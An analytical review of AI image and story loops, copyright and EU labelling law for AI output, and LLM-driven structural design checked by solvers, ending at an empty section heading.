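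Giving the loop a definite target may not solve the problem either. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that a startup asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and two other current models to copy the painting with basic drawing tools, and that the copies kept getting worse as the models revised them. This is a newsletter account of an informal test, so it is weak evidence.

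### Experiments that put people in the loop

The best direct tests of human involvement used stories instead of pictures. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) filled networks of 25 positions with people, GPT-4o or an equal mix of the two. Every network began with the same story, and over 25 rounds each participant chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it.

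The human-only networks had the lowest diversity overall, because people kept returning to John and his key. The AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories but became less diverse as they drifted towards cosmic and dreamlike themes. The mixed networks became more diverse over time and finished with the most diverse stories. However, human raters found the AI-only networks' stories more creative, giving them an average of 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the mixed networks.

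Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, asked where a person should enter the writing process. They divided writing into planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision, and collected 427 stories with the help of 333 participants. The all-human chains produced more diverse stories than the all-AI chains, the reverse of the result in Shiiku's networks, probably because these writers had to plan a story from a prompt instead of elaborating on an existing one. The all-AI stories were again rated more creative.

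Li and colleagues then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. When people did the planning, the stories became more diverse without losing creativity, and the effect lasted through the AI's later drafting and revision. When people did the revising, diversity also rose but creativity fell. Human drafting or reviewing increased diversity much less. Yet "a human in the loop" often means someone who reviews what the system has made, which was among the least effective roles for preserving variety. If the result carries over to pictures, a person would do more for variety by setting the direction at the start than by commenting on drafts. That is far from certain, since each chain had only six stages and produced text.

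### Originality by algorithm

Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, tried to keep pictures original by changing the software. Their program chooses concepts that fit together in an artwork but that individual artists rarely combine. In one example, the concepts "woman", "ukiyo-e" (a style of Japanese woodblock print), "machinery", "knife" and "hunter" led to a print of a kimono-clad huntress with a robotic arm.

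The sampler uses two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Both learned from the art collection WikiArt, after software had labelled each work with ten concepts from a list of 3,500. The first model learned which concepts occur together in single artworks, as a measure of coherence. The second learned which concepts occur anywhere in the same artist's work, as a measure of cultural familiarity. The first model proposes *N* = 256 combinations, and both models then rank them from most to least likely. If *R*<sub>coh</sub> and *R*<sub>con</sub> are a combination's ranks for coherence and for familiarity, its score is:

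*S* = (1 − β)(*N* − *R*<sub>coh</sub>) − β(*N* − *R*<sub>con</sub>)

Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.85, which gives most of the weight to unfamiliarity. A combination that ranks 10th for coherence and 200th for familiarity scores about −11. One that ranks first for coherence and 5th for familiarity scores about −175, so the less familiar combination wins.

The sampler is part of a larger loop. At each step, the sampler adds a concept to a pool, GPT-4o writes a prompt from the pool, and an image model draws the picture. The program then compares the prompt and picture with all the earlier ones and removes concepts that repeatedly fail to produce anything new. Unlike the loop of drawing and describing, this one is designed to produce novelty and uses a score to track it.

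For the human comparison, sixteen art students from Tallinn and Cologne chose concepts in place of the sampler. Each worked through ten steps, producing 160 pictures in total. The sampler, GPT-4o and a random selector each produced another 160 from the same starting concepts. Fifty people then compared pairs of pictures for originality and another fifty compared them for harmony, and each group made 5,000 comparisons.

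The students scored highest on originality (0.055), followed by the sampler (0.050) and GPT-4o (0.018). All three beat random selection, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. In the usual form of this scoring model, a student's picture would beat one from GPT-4o in about 51 of 100 comparisons. On harmony, the students and the sampler did not differ significantly, and both beat GPT-4o. The paper's claim that the sampler outperforms GPT-4o therefore holds for harmony but not for originality.

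The comparison also provides little evidence about artists working on their own, because the students had to choose from the fixed list, GPT-4o wrote their prompts, and the software showed them suggestions from GPT-4o or the sampler, about 15 percent of which they adopted. It is still a useful test of whether a person has to make one particular decision inside an automated loop. Over ten steps, an algorithm made that decision about as well as an art student.

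GPT-4o's weakness was repetition across the whole collection. On average, 59 percent of the concepts it chose in one run also appeared in its other runs, rising to 74.3 percent when it could choose any concept. Bioluminescence and cyberpunk were among its most frequent choices. The students and the sampler repeated concepts significantly less.

Artiles and colleagues then let the automated methods run for 200 steps from five starting pairs of concepts. The table shows how far the prompts moved from the start, how often they returned close to an earlier prompt, and when they reached 95 percent of their greatest distance.

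| Method | Greatest distance | Share of steps returning to earlier ideas | Step at which exploration levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Alien Sampler | 1.33 | 45% | 100 |
| GPT-4o, fixed list | 1.28 | 72% | 40 |
| GPT-4o, any concept | not reported | 95% | 25 |
| Random selection | 1.25 | 48% | 130 |

The sampler kept exploring for longer than GPT-4o, but the measurements were of text. No students took part in the long runs and the human ratings covered only the ten-step pictures, so the 200th picture may have been original, incoherent or both. The sampler also depends on earlier human choices. People chose the starting concepts and set the balance between coherence and strangeness. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that WikiArt mainly reflects a Western view of art history.

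### Sameness as a reason for oversight

Sameness differs from the errors that oversight usually targets, because each picture can be fine on its own. A reviewer has no reason to reject one well-made lighthouse. The repetition shows only when someone compares many of the pictures, so people who judge them one at a time, as Botto's voters do, can miss it. Requiring prior approval for every picture would have the same weakness and take far more work.

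A periodic check of the whole collection would suit this risk better. Software can measure the variety, since the embeddings that revealed the drift in these experiments take little compute to calculate. It can also restart a run from a fresh prompt when variety falls below a chosen level. A person still has to choose that level, because the right amount of variety depends on the purpose of the images. A company illustrating a catalogue, for example, may want a hundred pictures that look alike.

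## Human approval, authorship and labelling of published works

Even a single picture can harm people outside the studio once its maker publishes it. It may show a real person doing something they never did, copy another artist's work, or pass for a photograph, and strangers who see it may believe it or copy it.

### Harms that begin with publication

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of false depictions, including an image implying that celebrities took part in activities that never happened. The harm to the person shown is the same whether a human or a program chose the subject.

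Intimate images are a partial exception to the rule that harm starts with publication, because making one can violate a person even if nobody else sees it. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The transitional period ends on 2 December 2026.

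A picture may also infringe a copyright or trademark, for example by reproducing a protected character. The Commission treats legality and labelling as separate questions, so labelling such a picture as AI-generated does not make it lawful.

Finally, an AI-generated picture can mislead viewers about how it was made if they take it for a photograph, even when it depicts nobody who exists. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen turned down a Sony World Photography Award after revealing that he had made the winning picture with the image generator DALL-E, as Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman recount in *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art* (2025).

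A publisher can lose the chance to approve a work before release when the work is displayed as it is made, as happened with Botto's live installation in Hong Kong in March 2026. Klingemann was there, but he could at most supervise, because he saw each change when the audience did. The software also worked from the expressions of passers-by, who had more reason than most people to want someone to check the output first. A preview screen and a delay of a few seconds would have allowed this check, but would have made the piece less immediate. The case is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

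Even Botto's weekly vote is only a partial check, because it ranks pictures by popularity, and a popular picture can still resemble a real person or someone else's work.

### Authorship in the United States

US copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and the Copyright Office registers only works that have a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged that requirement with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a system he built, called the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he applied for registration in 2019, listed the machine as the sole author and named himself only as the owner. He described the picture on the form as "Created autonomously by machine".

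The Office refused, and in 2025 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) quotes the court's holding that an eligible work must "be authored in the first instance by a human being". Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined without comment on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

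The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal ended Thaler's claim but did not endorse the ruling below, and Morgan Lewis notes that the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a future case. Appeals courts in other parts of the country do not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, another law firm's commentary, overstates the law when it describes the refusal as essentially applying the requirement nationwide. The description is close to true in practice, because a single national office handles registration.

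The ruling also leaves open how much a person has to contribute to count as an author. By naming the machine as the author, Thaler gave up the argument that he was the author himself, so the courts decided only that a work without a human author gets no copyright.

The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the report's main conclusion, that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. This can happen if a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or if a person arranges the output creatively.

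IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office report's finding that, with current generally available technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture contained what the prompt specified, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression. It also added clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times changes this conclusion.

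On this reasoning, selecting or approving a finished output is very probably not enough for authorship either. A person who picks one picture out of 350 has not determined its composition, colours or figures. Someone who chooses twenty pictures and arranges them in a book may have a copyright in the arrangement, though not in each picture. However, the report is an agency's view, and a court could disagree with it.

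Botto's voters are therefore unlikely to count as authors of the pictures they send to auction. Klingemann shapes the models and the training, but Botto's rules keep him from working on individual images, which weakens his claim to authorship too. A buyer may own the NFT of a picture in which nobody holds a US copyright. An artist who uses PaintCopilot is in a much better position, because the artist can claim the strokes placed by hand, which remain visible beside those the AI added.

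The Office's test is hard to apply because control comes in degrees. A photographer chooses the position, the framing and the moment, but does not determine every leaf on a tree. Someone who types "a cat in a robe" chooses much less. The user of a tool such as reComposer, who edits the elements of a plan before the software draws it, falls between the two. The Office based its finding about prompts on the technology available in early 2025, so tools that give users finer control may lead to a different answer.

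A picture's lack of copyright affects who can stop others from copying it, but its publisher can still be liable if the picture copies someone else's work or defames the person it shows.

### Marking and labelling in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is meant to let people know when AI has generated or altered what they see, hear or read. It does not deal with authorship. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes three layers of rules: the binding Act, the Commission's non-binding Guidelines on interpreting it, and a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to demonstrate compliance.

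The duties depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an image generator and publishes pictures made with it is both.

| What the AI system produces | Who has the duty | What they must do | Effect of human review |
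|---|---|---|---|
| Images, video, audio or text in general | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a way to detect it | None |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Label it so that people notice | None |
| A deepfake in an evidently artistic work | Deployer | Disclose it without spoiling the work | None |
| Text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label it | Removes the duty, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

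#### Marks for machines

Providers may use watermarks, metadata or other techniques, as long as software can detect the mark and people can get a readable result. The European Commission considers a mark insufficient if there is no way to detect it. For an agent such as GenClaw, which writes a program before it produces a picture, the duty to mark covers the finished picture but not the code or the agent's intermediate reasoning.

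Standard editing does not trigger the duty. A program can remove red-eye, crop slightly or correct colours without marking the result, but adding a person to a photograph in a way that changes its meaning requires a mark. A narrow exemption also covers strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, that only a limited number of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see. It does not seem to cover an AI-generated drawing meant for an outside contractor.

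#### Labels for people

Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered picture, video or sound recording that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that someone could mistake for authentic or truthful. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The label must reach people by the time they first encounter the content, and they must be able to notice it without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough.

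The Commission reads "existing" broadly in its Guidelines, to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist. Under this reading, a realistic portrait of an invented woman can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a narrower reading.

Whether a photorealistic landscape made by software deceives people also depends on where they see it. It probably would not deceive people browsing Botto's auctions, who know that software made the pictures, but it probably would deceive readers of a travel brochure.

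The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the Act does not cover an individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity. Article 50 therefore does not require that person to add a label, though other laws, such as those on defamation or intimate images, may still apply.

#### The lighter rule for art

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but they can do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission's examples include a film with a digitally de-aged actor. The word "evidently" excludes doubtful cases, and the ordinary rule applies to works that are both informative and creative. The lighter rule does not affect the rights of the people shown or of other artists.

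Its practical effect on galleries is modest. In a July 2026 article for Art Basel, Anny Shaw points out that galleries, auction houses and museums have to label only those works made with AI that meet the definition of a deepfake, and that they can do so discreetly. An abstract picture by Botto, for example, would not need a visible label.

#### The exception for reviewed text

A deployer does not have to label AI-generated text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The Commission also expects the publisher to make it easy to find out who holds that responsibility and how to contact them.

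The Guidelines require a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, including by checking its facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, alter or reject it. Spell-checking, quick approval and review by another AI system are not enough. Botto's voters could not meet this standard if it applied to pictures, because they cannot alter the winning picture or reject all the candidates.

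Approval is also specific to a version, so the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. This is a sensible rule for any agent that keeps revising its work, because a person can only approve what they have seen.

Article 50's exception for human-reviewed text does not cover images. Review can catch errors in a text, but a deepfake still shows a fabricated scene after review. The deployer must disclose it even if an editor has studied it closely and published it under their own name.

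#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days before Article 50 took effect. It added the ban on systems for intimate imagery and postponed the rules for high-risk AI. It also gave providers more time, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026.

The delay covers only marking and detection. It does not extend to people who publish deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until December, an older image generator may therefore still produce unmarked pictures, but a company that publishes a deepfake made with it already has to add a label.

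Publishers need not label deepfakes generated before August. For text on matters of public interest, the requirement depends on the publication date, so an unreviewed article generated in July and published in September needs a label. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

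### What a signature can mean

A person who signs a picture or clicks "approve" may be claiming to have made it, agreeing to its release, or accepting responsibility for any problems with it. Painters who sign their work usually do all three. With AI systems, authorship, consent to publish and liability become separate, and one person's signature may cover only one of them.

Suppose a designer at an advertising agency prompts an image generator for a picture of a celebrity holding a client's product. The creative director approves it for publication, and the agency publishes it. The designer is probably not the author under the Copyright Office's standard, so the picture may have no author. Article 50 requires the agency rather than the designer to label the picture, because the Commission does not treat employees who follow a company's instructions as separate deployers. The client has no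 labelling duty if it only ordered the advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency.

The celebrity's consent is missing from this chain, and nobody at the agency can give it. A form that records only "approved by" would hide this omission. A better form would separately record who contributed which parts of the picture, who agreed to its release, who checked the rights of the people shown, and which organisation is responsible for it. Knobbe Martens recommends documenting human creative contributions for copyright purposes, but such a record would be just as useful in a dispute about a harmful picture.

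Someone can also be responsible for a newspaper article without being its author. An editor who checks and publishes an AI-written article does not become its author, but the exception in Article 50 applies only if someone accepts responsibility for the article.

Botto is named on its pictures, but as software it cannot be an author under *Thaler* or pay a fine. The Commission treats whoever decides to use a system and how to use it as the deployer, even in "decentralised workflows". That seems to point to BottoDAO, although the term fits an organisation with thousands of voting members awkwardly.

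### Who gets the credit in art reviews

Critics also divide responsibility unevenly between people and software. In an analysis of 39 newspaper articles about AI-based visual art, music and performance, Loivaranta and colleagues found that favourable articles tend to emphasise the human artist, while unfavourable ones often blame the AI.

The sample came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Times of India* and Finland's *Helsingin Sanomat*. It included 25 conventional reviews, five reports on art contests, and nine features or blogs. The articles date from 1993 to 2023, with 82 percent from 2018 or later. One researcher coded passages by how they described the human, the AI and the relation between them, and an assistant coded part of the material as a check. The team then sorted the articles by whether their evaluations were mostly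 positive or mostly negative, and compared this with the roles each article gave the artist and the AI.

A favourable article described a portrait by Gillian Wearing as very much her own work, which "happens to make use of AI". A hostile review of another exhibition complained of the "mindless doodlings and droolings" of the AI works. Some critics, however, admired what the AI had contributed, and one article praised a robot as "gracious and humble".

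Loivaranta and colleagues attribute the pattern to beliefs about intention. Critics often judge whether an artist has succeeded in communicating something, and they assume that software has nothing to communicate. By that standard, a work credited to AI can impress its audience but cannot succeed. The composer David Cope, whose program wrote music in the style of famous composers, told a newspaper that listeners were moved when they believed a person had written a piece, but would not admit to having been moved once he told them about the program.

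The study does not establish that critics shift the blame unfairly, because artists who direct the software closely may make better work. The paper reports no count of how often praise went with human credit, and 39 articles would be too few for a precise estimate. The search ended in May 2023, before most of today's image-making agents existed. To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to show critics the same work with different accounts of who made it. Loivaranta and colleagues cite experiments in which the general public preferred art presented as human-made, but professional critics may judge differently.

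## Who or what may accept a structural design

A structural design needs a definite yes or no before anyone builds from it, whereas critics can disagree about a picture indefinitely. The person or program that decides whether a design goes forward has acceptance authority. When an LLM proposes the design, that authority could lie with the LLM itself, an independent verifier such as a structural solver, or an engineer.

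An LLM that judges its own design may repeat the mistake that produced it. If it made a column too thin because it underestimated the wind, it will probably underestimate the wind again when it reviews the column. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo and colleagues cite findings that LLMs correct their own reasoning unreliably without outside feedback and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

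A solver calculates each result from the laws of mechanics, so persuasive wording in a proposal cannot change it. It is also fast enough to check every revision. But it tests only the building, loads and limits that someone has entered. Engineers can ask whether those are right, and can reject a design even if it satisfies every rule, but their time is too expensive for them to check every trial column size.

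A structural design can move forward to the next step in the software or to the building site, and different people or systems can have authority over each move. In PE-Loop, the frame-sizing agent, Jiang and colleagues give a solver sole authority over the software's steps. They state that no licensed engineer reviewed the resulting designs and that their work does not replace such a review.

### From a calculation to a verdict

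Structural solvers generally use finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces, such as lengths of beam, that meet at points called nodes. Each piece has a known stiffness, which relates the forces on it to the movement of its ends. For a single spring, the movement is the force divided by the stiffness. For a building, the solver combines the stiffnesses of all the pieces into one table *K*, lists the loads in *F*, and solves *Ku* = *F* for *u*, the movements of all the nodes. From these movements it calculates how far each beam bends and how much stress the material carries.

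The results become a verdict only when someone compares them with limits. For a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the sag of a beam, the margin is:

margin = (limit − demand) / limit

Demand here means the value the solver calculates. A positive margin means the design satisfies the limit. For a minimum requirement, the sign is reversed.

If a simply supported beam 2.5 metres long may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, the limit is 10 millimetres. If the solver calculates a sag of 12.1 millimetres, the margin is (10 − 12.1) / 10 = −0.21, and the beam fails the check. The bending stiffness of a rectangular beam grows with the cube of its depth, so a beam 10 percent deeper is 1.1³, or about 1.33, times as stiff. If we ignore its extra weight, the deeper beam sags by about 9.1 millimetres, so the margin is +0.09 and it passes.

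A building has to satisfy many limits at once, so Jiang and colleagues judge a design by its worst margin. The original beam sags too far, with a deflection margin of −0.21. Suppose its stress margin is +0.40. A rule based on the average would accept the beam because the average is positive, while a rule based on the worst margin would reject it.

A beam with a margin of +0.09 on sag has 9 percent of its allowance left. The margin alone does not give the chance that the beam will fail, because that also depends on how much the loads and materials vary. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) calculates failure probabilities and reports that none of the earlier LLM systems it surveyed did so.

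### A loop that repairs its own designs

Luo and colleagues connect these calculations to an LLM in a repair loop. A user describes a beam, truss or frame in ordinary language, and the LLM turns the description into dimensions, materials and loads. Before each analysis, software checks that the structural model has nodes, at least one fixed support and a correctly applied load. The software then draws a preview of the structure, and the solver starts only after the user confirms it. The preview is meant to catch misreadings, such as the LLM confusing the total length with a single span or pointing a load in the wrong direction.

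If the analysis shows that the design breaks any limit, the LLM receives a list that gives the calculated value, the limit and the excess for each failure. The list also restricts how the LLM may repair the design. In one example, a beam sags 21 percent more than the limit allows, so the LLM must choose a deeper section or a higher grade of material and may not make the section smaller. The solver then tests the revised design. After ten unsuccessful rounds, the system stops, marks the design as failed, lists the remaining violations and leaves the decision to the user.

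The test covered 44 cases: 29 beams, six trusses and nine frames. A single attempt by the LLM met the code in 56.8 percent of runs. Giving the LLM tools or splitting the work among five agents did not change that figure, but adding the repair loop raised it to 98.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from the trusses and frames, none of which had complied at the first attempt.

About six of the 440 runs with the loop still failed, all of them frames with an unsuitable layout. The loop can thicken a member but cannot add one, so ten rounds of resizing did not fix them. The system at least handed over these designs with a clear warning instead of presenting them as finished.

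The 98.6 percent measures how often the loop satisfies its own checker, because the program that drives the repairs also scores the result. Luo and colleagues tested the solver separately, against textbook answers and a second program. The 440 runs are ten repetitions of 44 cases, with the LLM on a setting that made its first proposals practically identical each time, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A script supplied the user's confirmations, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a person would notice a wrong span in the preview.

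Once a design complies, a second loop looks for improvements in safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. With both loops running, the designs used 5.8 percent less material, and the average of their lowest safety factors (capacity divided by demand) fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues treat the lost capacity as waste, and 6.7 is still generous. But spare capacity also protects a building against undetected mistakes, so the closer a loop trims a design to its limits, the more the building's safety depends on correct inputs.

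### How PE-Loop divides the work

PE-Loop designs the frames of whole buildings and can change both their layout and the size of their members. An ordinary search program, without an LLM, chooses the column size from 45 options between 0.30 and 2.50 metres, in steps of 50 millimetres. It tests the largest first. If that passes, it tests a size in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Six tests are enough to find the smallest column that works, since 2⁶ = 64 is more than 45. The solver then confirms the result.

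This method assumes that a thicker column never makes the worst margin worse. If that is false, the program may fail to find a smaller column, but the final confirmation still prevents it from returning a column that fails the solver's checks.

If even the largest column fails, the LLM is told which limits the building broke and chooses one change. It can adjust the beams or the concrete, add a core or a wall, reshape a core, or switch to another system for resisting sideways loads. The LLM influences which design the solver tests next, but it cannot declare a design acceptable.

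The LLM contributes less to this than it may seem. On 59 tasks that a search program can solve by itself, such a program found valid designs as often as PE-Loop. PE-Loop used fewer solver runs, and 72 percent of its designs passed a later wind test, compared with 19 to 31 percent of the search program's. But PE-Loop's designs needed 5.7 percent more concrete.

Jiang and colleagues score escalation separately from passes and crashes, so that an agent can legitimately stop without claiming success. PE-Loop escalated in 8 to 12 percent of its runs in the main test, depending on the LLM. An exhaustive search had already found a solution to every task counted in that figure, so "ESCALATED" meant that PE-Loop had run out of attempts, not that no design existed. An engineer who received such a case would be right to try other layouts before telling the client that the building was impossible.

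Letting the software try for longer before it calls for help does not always improve results. In a single comparison, Jiang and colleagues raised the limit from 15 solver runs to 25 and allowed an extra round of changes, and the success rate fell from 91.5 to 81.5 percent. The LLM had used the extra rounds to alter some layouts that did not need changing.

### Replacing the solver with a language model

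To test PE-Loop, Jiang and colleagues assembled VB-Bench, a collection of 3,577 building instances under codes from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. Some are synthetic, and others reconstruct buildings from published descriptions. The main results come from only 130 instances that need an extra core or wall, each attempted three times with each of four LLMs. These results exclude easier buildings, which every system solved about 94 to 98 percent of the time, and 20 very tall ones, which no system solved.

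A separate experiment changed only the source of the verdict in the loop. It used 60 of the 130 buildings, again with three attempts at each, and one LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed the changes. The solver accepted or rejected each design in one version, the same LLM did in another, and a stronger LLM did in a third. The LLM judges saw the brief, the code limits and the dimensions of the design, but none of the solver's results. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

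| Source of the verdict | Designs accepted, out of 180 | Accepted designs that met the limits | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 140 | 140 | 0% |
| The LLM that proposed the changes | 89 | 37 | 58.43% |
| A stronger LLM | 72 | 31 | 56.94% |

Most of the designs that an LLM judge accepted were noncompliant, and the stronger model was hardly any better. The judges also led the loop to use about 45 percent of its solver runs on misguided repairs.

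The solver that accepted the designs also scored them, so the zero in its row is true by definition. The 60 buildings were also harder than average, since they accounted for 33 of PE-Loop's 34 failures in the main test with this LLM, so the share of wrong acceptances might be lower on ordinary buildings.

A more important limitation is that the judges saw no calculations. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM cannot tell from a frame's dimensions alone whether the frame complies. An LLM that could read the solver's report might do much better, but the experiment did not test one.

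The main test offers some evidence on that point. It compared PE-Loop with four general-purpose coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents could call the same solver but decided for themselves when to stop and what to submit. Codex produced compliant designs in 83 percent of attempts with one LLM and 14 percent with another, while PE-Loop produced them in 77 to 91 percent of attempts across all four LLMs.

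Jiang and colleagues attribute PE-Loop's steadiness to the solver deciding whether a design passes. But part of the difference between PE-Loop and the coding agents arose because many of the agents' runs timed out or produced no valid answer. One agent, Openclaw, timed out in 93 percent of its runs with the LLM Kimi K3, so those runs are little evidence of its judgement. With GLM 5.2 Fast, Claude Code did better than PE-Loop, with 87 percent of its designs compliant against 77 percent. An agent that consults a solver can therefore do well even when it makes the final decision on what to submit, but its results depend heavily on which LLM it uses.

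### Compliance in the loop and full verification

A design that satisfies the solver inside the loop may still fail other tests. Jiang and colleagues tested every finished design in simulated winds and a simulated earthquake based on a recorded one. PE-Loop had no access to these tests while it worked. They also ran what they call a constructability check, which requires the clear span of a beam (the distance between the faces of its columns) to be at least four times its depth. A design counted as fully verified only if it passed everything.

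| LLM used in PE-Loop | Passed in the loop | Passed earthquake test | Passed wind test | Passed constructability check | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |

The rate of fully verified success was thus only about 24 to 36 percent. PE-Loop still had the highest rate of any system with three of the four LLMs, and with the fourth it trailed by a margin small enough to be chance.

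The constructability figures are low because PE-Loop thickens columns before making other changes and, by default, makes each beam 0.8 times as deep as the column is wide. With columns 6 metres apart, a column 1.45 metres wide leaves a clear span of 4.55 metres and requires a beam 1.16 metres deep under that default. The span is then only 3.9 times the depth, which breaks the rule.

The runs in the table did not include a step that enforces this rule. Jiang and colleagues tested that step only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before each solver run, the step caps column size and reduces the depth of any beam that would break the rule. The share of designs that passed in the loop fell from 91.3 to 61.5 percent, because many of the earlier passes had relied on very thick columns. Fully verified success rose from 35.6 to 45.4 percent, and the designs used about 10 percent less concrete, but more than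 half of the attempts still failed at least one test.

### What a solver cannot judge

#### Checks that nobody included

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about half of the designs that passed in the loop broke the beam rule. The solver's calculations were correct, but the rule was not among the limits it applied.

PE-Loop still lacks other checks. The checks that Jiang and colleagues list for the loop mostly concern the building as a whole, such as how far each storey sways and whether the building twists. Their test software does not output the forces in individual members, so it cannot apply a limit on how heavily a column may be compressed. The later earthquake and wind tests use the same physical model as the loop, so an error in that model would affect both. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that their certificate covers compliance with the rules they included, not the safety of a building.

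#### Wrong loads

A solver's results also depend on the model it analyses, and LLMs increasingly build that model. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of agents that turn a written description into a model for the engineering program SAP2000. The agents modelled ten irregular frames, ten times each. On average, 90 percent of their models gave results within 1 percent of those from models the researchers built by hand. In the failed runs, the agents gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads, or added loads that were not in the description.

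A missing load is especially dangerous because it makes a design look safer than it is. Suppose an LLM leaves out a quarter of the load on the beam that sagged by 12.1 millimetres. The solver will calculate a sag of about 9.1 millimetres and a margin of +0.09, the same as for the deeper beam, even though this beam has not been strengthened and is still inadequate.

Agents make fewer mistakes on two-dimensional frames. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that divided the steps between two LLMs was right every time on 18 of 20 frames and 90 percent of the time on the other two. Versions that used one LLM throughout averaged between 69 and 90 percent correct. One of these was given storey heights of 5, 4 and 3 metres and placed the third floor at 13 metres instead of 12.

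These systems check their own models for duplicated nodes and unconnected members, and they rebuild any model that fails these checks. But the checks cannot detect a missing load, because the omission does not affect the frame's geometry.

Analysing the design in a second program may not reveal a missing load. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that produce input files for three engineering programs, with an accuracy of at least 90 percent on every frame tested. The agents translate all three files from a single record of the geometry and loads. If a load is missing from that record, it will be missing from all three files, and the programs will give the same wrong answer.

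The researchers could find these errors because they already had correct models to compare against. An engineer on a real project has no such model and has to inspect the one the agents produced. The commercial programs make this fairly easy, since they display the geometry, supports and loads before the analysis starts.

#### A wrong brief

VB-Bench avoids one version of this problem. In 21 of the 130 main tasks, the LLM has to work out the shape of the building from a sketch or photographs. The solver then tests the design on the correct shape, even if the LLM misread the picture. This is a reasonable way to separate design errors from reading errors in an experiment. A real project has no stored correct shape, so if the LLM misread the picture, the solver would analyse the wrong building.

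A brief can also be wrong before any software processes it. If a client asks for office floors and later fills one with archive shelving, the load in the model will be too low even though every calculation is correct. The system by Luo and colleagues asks about ambiguous wording and lists contradictory requirements for the user to resolve. It handled 30 of 33 difficult requests correctly at first, and all 33 after its developers fixed the faults. But these checks cannot catch a mistake in a brief that is clear and consistent.

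#### Ground conditions

The frames in all three experiments by Geng and colleagues stand on supports that cannot move. Real foundations settle, and when one corner settles more than another, it puts extra stress on the frame above. A solver can calculate that stress only if someone supplies the amount of settlement. Finding soft clay under one corner of the site takes boreholes and someone who can interpret them.

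### Dividing acceptance between a solver and an engineer

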